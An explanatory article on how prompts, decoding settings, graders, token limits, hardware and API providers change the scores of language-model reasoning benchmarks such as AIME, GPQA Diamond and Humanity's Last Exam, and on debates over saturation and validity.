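# Benchmark saturation and how evaluation set-up changes the scores of reasoning methods

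## How a reasoning benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, much of this work has compared how well models reason through problems in mathematics, science and programming that take several steps to solve. Companies with a new model and research groups with a new reasoning method usually publish a table of benchmark scores, and the new model or method usually scores highest on most of the benchmarks.

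A score in such a table depends on both the model and how the test was run. The harness is the software around the model that sends the prompts, supplies any tools, collects the answers and scores them. On some tests the model works as an agent, meaning it uses a tool, reads the result and continues from there. The scaffold is the part of the harness that provides the tools and runs this loop.

A reasoning method is either a training recipe, which changes the model itself, or an answering procedure, which leaves the model unchanged and uses more computation on each question. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) names two main training recipes: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to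 right answers. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) measures three answering procedures: majority voting, best-of-n (generate n answers and let a scoring rule pick one) and a higher "reasoning effort", which makes the model write more before it answers. The two kinds of method overlap in practice, because reinforcement learning also tends to lengthen a model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes this effect.

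### The tests

Five benchmarks turn up in most arguments about reasoning scores.

- **MATH-500**: 500 competition mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, held them back from an older test set, MATH, after putting its other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students with 30 questions a year, each with a whole number as its answer.
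- **GPQA Diamond**: 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept a question only if both expert annotators got it right and most skilled non-experts got it wrong.
- **SWE-bench Verified**: 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which an agent has to fix in the project's code.
- **Humanity's Last Exam (HLE)**: 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

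### One question, start to finish

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about a small oval bone embedded near the tail in hummingbirds. The question asks how many paired tendons this bone supports, so the answer is a number. This section describes how HLE's own harness handles the question and how another harness could have handled it.

First, the harness wraps the question in a prompt template. HLE's template instructs the model to give an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. Templates are not standardized, even for a test with a format as simple as GPQA Diamond's. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the labs, compared the templates that four public harnesses use for GPQA Diamond and found that all four were different. One ends with an instruction to think step by step. Another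 includes that instruction and also requires a last line in a fixed format. The third has the format requirement but no instruction to think step by step, and the fourth only instructs the model to answer with a letter.

The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the program chooses among them. At temperature 0 the program always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it chooses less likely tokens more often. Top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together add up to p. A token limit stops the text at a set length, even if it is unfinished.

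Phan and colleagues used temperature 0 where they could, but o1 and o3-mini accepted only temperature 1, and one of Google's models ran at 0.7. The four GPQA Diamond harnesses default to temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. DeepSeek used 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95, because greedy decoding made its long answers repetitive. It also set a limit of 32,768 tokens.

The result may be many pages of text, and the harness has to find the number of tendons in it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, extracted arithmetic answers by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". Harnesses for GPQA Diamond typically use a text-search pattern. With either method, a right answer scores zero if the model phrases it in a way the pattern misses. A response that reaches the token limit before its last line also scores zero. HLE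 uses a second language model, o3-mini, to extract the answer.

The same o3-mini is also HLE's grader. A grader is the rule, program or second model that decides whether an answer is correct. Here, o3-mini checks whether the extracted answer matches the reference answer, which is the one the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and allows a small margin for numerical answers. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. They include an example of a trigonometric formula written in two ways that look different but are equal, which a plain text comparison would mark as a mismatch. For multiple-choice tests, comparing letters is enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a set of software tests that run the agent's code.

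None of these graders checks the reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues note that a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps counts as correct. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong.

Each question is scored 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average. That average depends on which questions are included. About 14% of HLE's questions need an image. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not read images, so Phan and colleagues scored them on the text-only questions and listed them, with an asterisk, in the same table as models that had taken the full test. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of trouble with its infrastructure.

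### Pass@1, pass@k and majority vote

At any temperature above zero, the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Evaluators therefore often sample several answers per question, which they can turn into a score in at least three ways.

Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt. With k sampled answers to a question, the usual estimate is the fraction of them that are right:

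pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where each p is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark score is the mean of this over all questions. DeepSeek sampled up to 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA Diamond, and 16 for MATH-500.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The standard way to compute it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw n samples per question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the questions:

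pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong.

Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting, or self-consistency, which samples several answers from a model and submits the most common one. It needs no training or second model, but it works only when answers can match exactly, so it suits numerical answers but not essays. On a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM model to 74.4%, from 56.5% with one greedy answer.

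Suppose the reference answer to an AIME-style question is 73, and five sampled answers are 118, 73, 118, 73 and 118. Two of the five are right, so this question contributes 0.4 to pass@1. At least one is right, so it contributes 1 to pass@5. The most common answer is 118, so it contributes 0 under majority vote. If one of the 118s had been 73 instead, pass@1 would rise to 0.6, pass@5 would stay at 1, and majority vote would rise from 0 to 1.

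For the original five samples, the pass@k formula gives a pass@2 of 0.7, since both samples are wrong in three of the ten possible pairs. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The gaps are large on real tests. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) scores 33.3% on AIME 2025 when accuracy is averaged over four answers per question, and 46.7% under pass@4. The model gave 40 right answers out of 120, with at least one right answer on 14 of the 30 questions.

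Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of having an oracle, someone who already knows which answer passes, pick the best of k samples. A user with a hard question has no oracle, so pass@k gives some indication of what a model can reach but greatly overstates what a user will get. Their own programming model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and for 77.5% of problems at least one of 100 samples passed the tests. When they had to pick one of the 100 without seeing the tests, and took the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

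### How precise a score is

A test with 30 questions can't measure very finely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar ones, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to fall from the score on the pool. For questions marked 1 or 0 the answer is short. If s is the accuracy, a single mark has variance s(1 − s), and averaging over n independent questions divides that by n. The standard error is the square root:

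SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 (AIME) | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% |
| 80% | 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 40% | 2,500 (HLE) | 1.0 point | 38% to 42% |

The formula applies to a single run. Averaging several runs reduces the error that comes from luck in the sampled answers, but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In Miller's worked example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, sampling four answers per question halves the variance, and sampling infinitely many would remove only two-thirds of it. Luck in the answers can still change a score considerably. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), one model took AIME 2024 repeatedly, and its single-run scores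 ranged from 60% to 80% while the running average settled near 72%.

The standard error does not account for saturation or contamination, two common complaints about benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to benchmark questions or answers, in training or through search during the test.

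### From scores to a table

Some papers average over several benchmarks, and the result depends on how they weight each one. Lightman and colleagues compared ways of picking the best of 100 sampled solutions on four recent exams. Three had 45 to 60 questions, and the hardest had 84. They pooled all the questions, so the hardest exam counts the most, and their best method scores 72.9%. A plain mean of its four exam scores would be about 76.7%. The weighting can also change the order of the methods, even though the models and answers are the same. A reward model (a second model trained to predict whether a solution is right) beats majority vote by 63.8% to 61.3% when the questions are pooled, but majority vote leads by 66.7% to 66.2% under the plain mean.

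Most release tables list each benchmark's score separately instead of averaging them. The table in *DeepSeek-R1* is typical. It has a column for each model and 21 rows of benchmark results, grouped into English, code, mathematics and Chinese. Each cell contains one number, and a metric such as "Pass@1" appears beside the benchmark's name. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 has 79.8% and o1 has 79.2%, a gap of less than a fifth of the value of one question. A single run at 80% on 30 questions has a standard error of 7.3 points, and DeepSeek's repeated sampling can remove only part of that error.

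The two scores also come from different sources. DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its own temperature, top-p, token limit and sample counts in an appendix, which is more than many releases do. But the table has no column for these settings, the prompt, the grader, the tokens each model used or the standard error. Miller points out that researchers customarily print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant.

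Some omissions are unlikely to be fixed by an appendix. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that labs use about 50 benchmarks to guide development and then publish results on a selection of public ones. He says that no lab discloses which of the public benchmarks it had been optimising for.

Research papers are easier to check because many state their settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected these settings for 21 openly available reasoning models, most of which have a reported pass@1 on AIME 2024. The temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, the token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of answers used to compute each pass@1 from 1 to 64.

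## Four views of what the scores show

Researchers disagree about how much these differences in settings matter. Makers of combined indices think most of the differences cancel out over enough benchmarks. One group that checks other researchers' results thinks the differences explain many of the gains reported in papers on reasoning methods. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam worry more that older tests have become too easy, and critics of that exam reply that harder questions are of little use if the reference answers are wrong.

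### Scores over many benchmarks track ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of the labs, publishes a combined score called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index has limitations but compares language models more usefully than any other existing metric. The company runs every model itself, with the same prompts and scoring rules.

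Averaging also limits the damage from any one mistake. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of HLE, counts for 10% of the index, so a bad prompt that lowers a model's score there by five points lowers its index score by half a point. Averaging over many tests partly cancels unrelated errors, but not errors that affect every test. The average will be too low if a faulty connection cuts a model's answers short throughout, and too high if a lab has trained its model towards all the public benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to test sets that model developers cannot see, to prevent such gaming.

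Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make a more formal case. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their method places models and benchmarks on a single scale even when no two models took the same set of tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the three quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

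On their scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. If a benchmark has a slope of 5 and a difficulty of 2.4, the formula gives them scores of 18% and 78%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 1, both models score above 99%, although the gap in capability is the same. The easier benchmark is saturated for these two models, but it can still separate weaker ones, and those differences contribute to the joint scale.

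One capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) is 0.71. The number also predicts a model's "time horizon", which is the evaluation group METR's estimate of how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number predicted the logarithm of this time with an R² of 0.85. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of the 18 had a higher R² than the capability number, but on small samples.

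Independent reruns are the other evidence for this view. Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the score from its own run. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. However, the comparison could miss a real overstatement of two points, because its standard errors of two to three points include variation from the choice of test questions, which affects both scores alike. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's.

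A common scale does not explain why models improve on so many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The article finds a little evidence for the contingent one in a second, weaker pattern, in which several of Anthropic's Claude models do better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level predicts. In a contingent world, an index may not predict performance on a new kind of task, because it may cover only what developers have chosen to work on.

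### Many reported gains come from the set-up

An index compares whole models, often released months or years apart. A paper on a reasoning method usually makes a much finer comparison, between one model before and after a particular kind of training. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are not rigorous enough to support their conclusions. On a test as short as AIME, changing the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices) can shift the score by more than the gains reported in many papers.

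Hochlehnert and colleagues see a pattern familiar from other parts of machine learning. In continual learning, where a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and in two other subfields, properly tuned simple baselines beat months of published progress. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because very small changes, such as a different random seed, can alter its results considerably. When the team re-ran recent methods in one harness, most gains from reinforcement learning shrank, while those from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

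In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a narrower complaint about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, some of which had reported surprising results. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported that a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points with correct ones. Chandak and colleagues found that in most of the seven papers, the untrained model scored well below what its developer or an independent evaluation had published.

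A low starting score can create an apparent gain in reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems, but the harness fails to recognise a quarter of its correct answers because of the form they are written in. Its measured score is 45%. Training that only teaches the model to write answers in the expected form would raise the score to 60%, and the paper would report a 15-point improvement. A better answer-matching pattern would raise the score by the same amount without any training. Chandak and colleagues list several other fixes of this kind, such as using the recommended temperature, raising the token limit and adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

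Chandak and colleagues' method is limited because they mostly compare published scores from different harnesses. A better harness might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the gain from training would remain. Testing this requires running the model before and after training under the same conditions, so they ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score.

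Some of the surprising results may also be real but hold only in some settings. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine claims that one training example can be as effective as a whole dataset, or that rewards need not be accurate. They link the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already matches the task.

Extra computation also makes scores harder to interpret. Majority voting over 40 answers uses about 40 times as much computation as answering once, and the longer answers that often follow reinforcement learning use more too. If a method scores higher only because it uses more computation, a user could have given the old method the same amount. A compute-matched comparison, which allows each method the same amount of computation, shows whether the new method still scores higher.

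### Saturated tests need harder replacements

A better harness cannot fix a test whose questions are too easy. Phan and colleagues built HLE because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that labs had long used as a standard measure of knowledge. At that level, the test was of little use for comparing the best models or measuring how fast they were improving.

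To address this, they asked specialists for questions at the edge of their own fields. Each question needed one clear answer that a grader could check but that a quick web search would not find. The organisers then used adversarial filtering, which meant testing each question on several leading models and sending human reviewers only those the models answered wrongly.

The S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues shows why this appeals to people who compare models. A benchmark separates two models best when its difficulty is close to their capability. Adversarial filtering starts a test near the bottom of the curve, where every model does badly, so that scores have room to rise. But the curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top, so a new test of this kind barely distinguishes between models until some of them begin to succeed. For this reason, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates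 the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Makers of indices follow the same policy. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, it removed GPQA Diamond, which it called an exceptional test of scientific reasoning that models had now saturated. The current index includes HLE-Diamond and only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark.

Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

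### Validity comes before difficulty

A test can be very hard without measuring what its makers intended. Such a test lacks construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark targets. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Reasoning is similar, so benchmarks use grade-school word problems as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning and an exact match with the reference answer as a proxy for having reasoned well, though either proxy can fail.

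Bean and colleagues break construct validity into several kinds:

- **Face validity**: the test looks, on its surface, like a reasonable measure of the ability.
- **Content validity**: the questions cover all the important parts of the ability.
- **Ecological and predictive validity**: the test resembles real use, and its scores predict later performance.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity**: scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and agree less with tests of different ones.

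AIME shows that a benchmark can lack content validity even when every reference answer is right. Contestants may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do on similar problems with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with these questions. Their 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. Even so, the study found some weakness in almost every article.

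Critics of HLE start with a more basic requirement, that the question makes sense and the reference answer is right. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a problem valid if it is consistent and gives enough information to determine its answer, and an answer valid if it is correct for the problem as written, including its units and format. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, argue that errors do more harm as questions get harder, because many questions are then near the limit of what models can do and small flaws can decide the result. They also warn that flaws may cluster in particular subjects or styles of problem, which would favour some models over others.

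Adversarial filtering, which removes the questions that models answer correctly, can raise the share of faulty questions in a benchmark. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong reference answer, and models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. A model that correctly answers a faulty question is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in. If all 50 stay in, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Only a careful human check after filtering can lower it again.

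FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, doubts that HLE had such a check. In an audit, it estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules did not require them to verify every answer in full.

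### Where the views are compatible

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* share an author, Samuel Albanie, and their findings are compatible. The first estimates that the best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year. Set-up effects of a few points can't produce a trend of that size across dozens of benchmarks, but they can easily produce a few extra right answers on AIME. They can also affect the order of models at the top of an index. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, roughly four months of progress, so an index can be right about the trend and still give little reason to prefer the first-ranked model to the third.

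Epoch AI, whose work supports the case for indices, also agrees with much of the criticism of careless set-ups. It warns that small changes in prompts or settings can change results significantly. In its experience, the prompt matters little for current reasoning models on simple tests such as GPQA Diamond, but the choice of scaffold greatly affects results on agent tasks.

The demands for harder tests and for valid ones are also compatible. Zhai and colleagues repair HLE's questions where they can, but require each one to still test what its author intended. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set, is less than half as long as the original. Bean and colleagues would probably approve of the smaller size, since they think a small, well-designed test can be more valid than a large one. They also advise checking whether a required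 answer format lowers scores, which is close to Chandak and colleagues' complaint about low baselines.

The views based on indices and on construct validity are harder to reconcile. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no better than rankings from benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". Epoch AI found a similar but weaker result, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

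This agreement is useful to anyone building an index, because tests that agree can share a scale. But it also suggests that a "reasoning" score may mostly reflect how capable a model is overall, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a new method improves reasoning in particular. The agreement may also be partly due to the choice of models. Those with published sizes in the study by Desai and colleagues range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and almost any test will rank a very large model above a tiny one. The tests might disagree more about models of similar strength.

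Seven points remain in dispute.

| Disputed point | One position | Competing position |
|---|---|---|
| Size of set-up effects | Index makers: usually small, since independent reruns match developers' scores | Critics of reported gains: often as large as the improvement that a paper claims |
| Choice of harness | Index makers: the same conditions for every model | Critics of reported gains: a shared harness, but with the sampling settings that suit each model |
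| Noise | Index makers: it largely averages out over many benchmarks | Critics of reported gains: it can swamp a gain on a test of 30 or 40 questions |
| Compute | Index makers: let each model use its full token allowance and report the cost separately | Critics of reported gains: a method has to win at equal cost |
| Meaning of saturation | HLE's organisers: models have outgrown the questions, so the field needs harder ones | Validity critics: models may have mastered a narrow set of questions and not the wider skill |
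| Correctness of reference answers | HLE's organisers: expert authors and reviewers make the answers reliable enough to compare models | Validity critics: errors are common enough to distort scores and comparisons |
| What HLE measures | HLE's organisers: expert-level knowledge and reasoning on closed questions | Validity critics: a mixture of that and agreement with faulty answers |

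## How far prompts, decoding settings and grading move a score

Researchers disagree about how much set-up affects scores partly because they have tested different models and benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with independent runs and found that the two matched. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested much smaller models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and found that almost every setting affected the scores. Both findings can be right, because a setting's effect depends on the model, the test and how the harness extracts the answer.

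### Prompts

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed details of prompts that have nothing to do with a question's meaning, such as spacing and separators, and found that a model's score could move by tens of points. Rankings could move too. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open models, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*

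Also in 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran a public leaderboard for them, looked into why different sources reported different MMLU scores for the same models. It found three implementations of the test, each with a different way of determining the model's answer. One compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters. Another checked which token the model would produce next, out of all possible tokens. The third compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their wording. A model can give B the highest probability among the letters but C the highest among the full answers, so it can get a question right under one method and wrong under another.

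In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found the same problem with newer software. They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages, each with greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The model scored 46% in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 62% in Stanford's HELM and 68% in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect compared the probabilities of the answer letters, while the other two compared those of full answers, in different ways. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but the standard error from that draw is only about three points, too small to explain a 22-point gap.

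When a score changes with the prompt, the cause may be the model or the scoring method. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. On multiple-choice tests, the older method compared the model's probabilities for the options. In the newer method, the model wrote out an answer, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked whether it matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the older method, depending on the prompt. Under the newer method, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

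Model rankings also became more consistent across prompts. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order still varied considerably with the prompt. The comparison also changes the task as well as the scoring, because writing out an answer is different from assigning probabilities to ready-made ones. The result best supports the case against probability scoring, which makes little sense for reasoning models anyway because they need to write before they answer.

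A model's average score can also stay steady across prompts while its results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 prompts. The model's answers got the same mark under every prompt on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, some prompts led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, and these differences largely cancelled out in the score. The choice of prompt therefore still matters to anyone who wants to know which questions a model can solve, and not just how many.

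Some prompts, such as the instruction to think step by step, are meant to improve the model's reasoning. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same answer extraction throughout. On eight model configurations without built-in reasoning, five techniques beat a plain request for the answer by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. On four configurations that already reason before they answer, the largest gain was 0.51 points, which was also not significant. One technique, in which the model first writes its own background document, lowered accuracy by about three points.

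This is probably because reasoning models already do what these prompts ask for. Preet and colleagues used each technique's published wording without tuning it for each model, so a carefully adapted prompt might do better. They also collected only one answer per question, at temperature 0. But the gains from published techniques are now smaller than the error bars on most of the field's tests.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it varied both the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At high reasoning effort, the model's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same implementation. The test is too small to rule out an effect of a point or two, which could change the ranking of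 the top models.

Leaving out the chat template can still lower a model's score considerably. The template is the fixed layout of the conversations that developers train chat models on, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried three formats: a mathematics prompt inside the template, the question alone inside the template, and the question alone without the template. Instruction-trained models did best with the first and lost accuracy without a template. Some base models, which have had no instruction training, may do better with the question alone and no template. Using the same format for a base model and its trained version therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

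All of these experiments leave the question itself unchanged. Rankings are less stable under *FormInv* (May 2026), a protocol that rewords mathematics questions without changing their meaning. When the rewording reverses the order of a comparison, GPT-4o ties for first of nine models with no failures, and Claude Sonnet comes seventh with a 16.7% failure rate. When it replaces a term with its definition, Sonnet comes third and GPT-4o seventh. The most extreme reversals rest on groups of only 24 and 26 questions, so a few answers can decide the order. These reversals may also reflect a real weakness in the models, since a model that understands a problem should solve it in either wording.

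### Temperature, top-p and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models at eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9. For each setting, they averaged ten runs on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (a 40-question contest set) and three on MATH-500. Changing the temperature moved the average by up to 15 points. Changing top-p in the same way, with the temperature fixed at 0.8, moved it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to raise the best scores but also increased variation between runs. Low temperatures can lower scores because long answers may start to repeat themselves, as DeepSeek found.

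The 15-point range for temperature and the 8-point range for top-p are each the largest found across 27 combinations of model and test, so both are partly luck. Single AIME runs of these models vary with a standard deviation of at least about 5 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 5 points, and the largest of several such differences would be greater. Noise of this size leaves much of the 15-point range unexplained, but it makes the 8-point range much weaker evidence that top-p matters.

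Hardware also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical models on five computing clusters with different processors, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Processors round long sums, and the rounding depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. When two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text differs from that token on.

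This mechanism doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones, and eight points on AIME is between two and three questions. Hardware therefore looks more like another source of noise than a setting that makes a model better or worse, and averaging over enough runs should remove most of that noise. The same may be true of evaluation software. The team ran two models in both lighteval and evalchemy. The first scored 26.6% in both packages, and the second scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point gap is hard to distinguish from chance.

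For current models, turning reasoning on or off affects scores far more than temperature or top-p does. Preet and colleagues found that turning it on raised GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, treats scores with and without reasoning as different measurements, and likewise scores from greedy and sampled answers. Changing the mode can change which reasoning model scores higher.

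Requesting no reasoning does not always stop a model from reasoning. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning effort, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. They noticed this only because they logged the number of reasoning tokens for every answer. An evaluator who records only the requested setting could easily, and unknowingly, compare a model that reasoned with one that did not.

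### Token limits

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gives an answer, so a low token limit can make it fail many questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues gradually lowered the limit for three small models and found large drops in accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. Even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, answers that came close to it were almost always wrong.

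Models still get some of those questions wrong when the limit is raised. The same team found that longer answers are more often wrong even when they finish, probably in part because models write more when a problem is hard. The loss from a low limit is therefore smaller than the share of answers it cuts off, but it can still change a ranking. For example, model A might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without a limit, and model B 76. If A writes much more than B, a limit might cut off 15 of A's answers and none of B's. If eight of those 15 would have been right, A's score drops to 72, below B's.

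Newer models need higher limits on output length. Some papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined used a limit of 3,000 tokens, which suited the older mathematics models those papers tested. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly. Artificial Analysis now lets every reasoning model produce the longest output its developer allows, and caps other models at 16,384 tokens.

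This problem is easy to detect because the harness can count how many answers hit the limit. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking that rate before trusting any score from a reasoning model. Few release tables include it, though, and readers can't work it out from the score.

### API providers

Most evaluators of large models send each prompt to an API provider, a company that runs the model and returns the text. The developer or a partner usually offers a closed model, but dozens of companies may offer the same open model, with different software, hardware and limits. Epoch AI concluded that bugs and instability at providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models.

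It tested this by running five open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers, with four runs each and everything else unchanged. Scores differed between providers for every model. The causes were mostly mundane:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Some returned empty or unfinished answers although the model had not reached the token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than the one they advertised.
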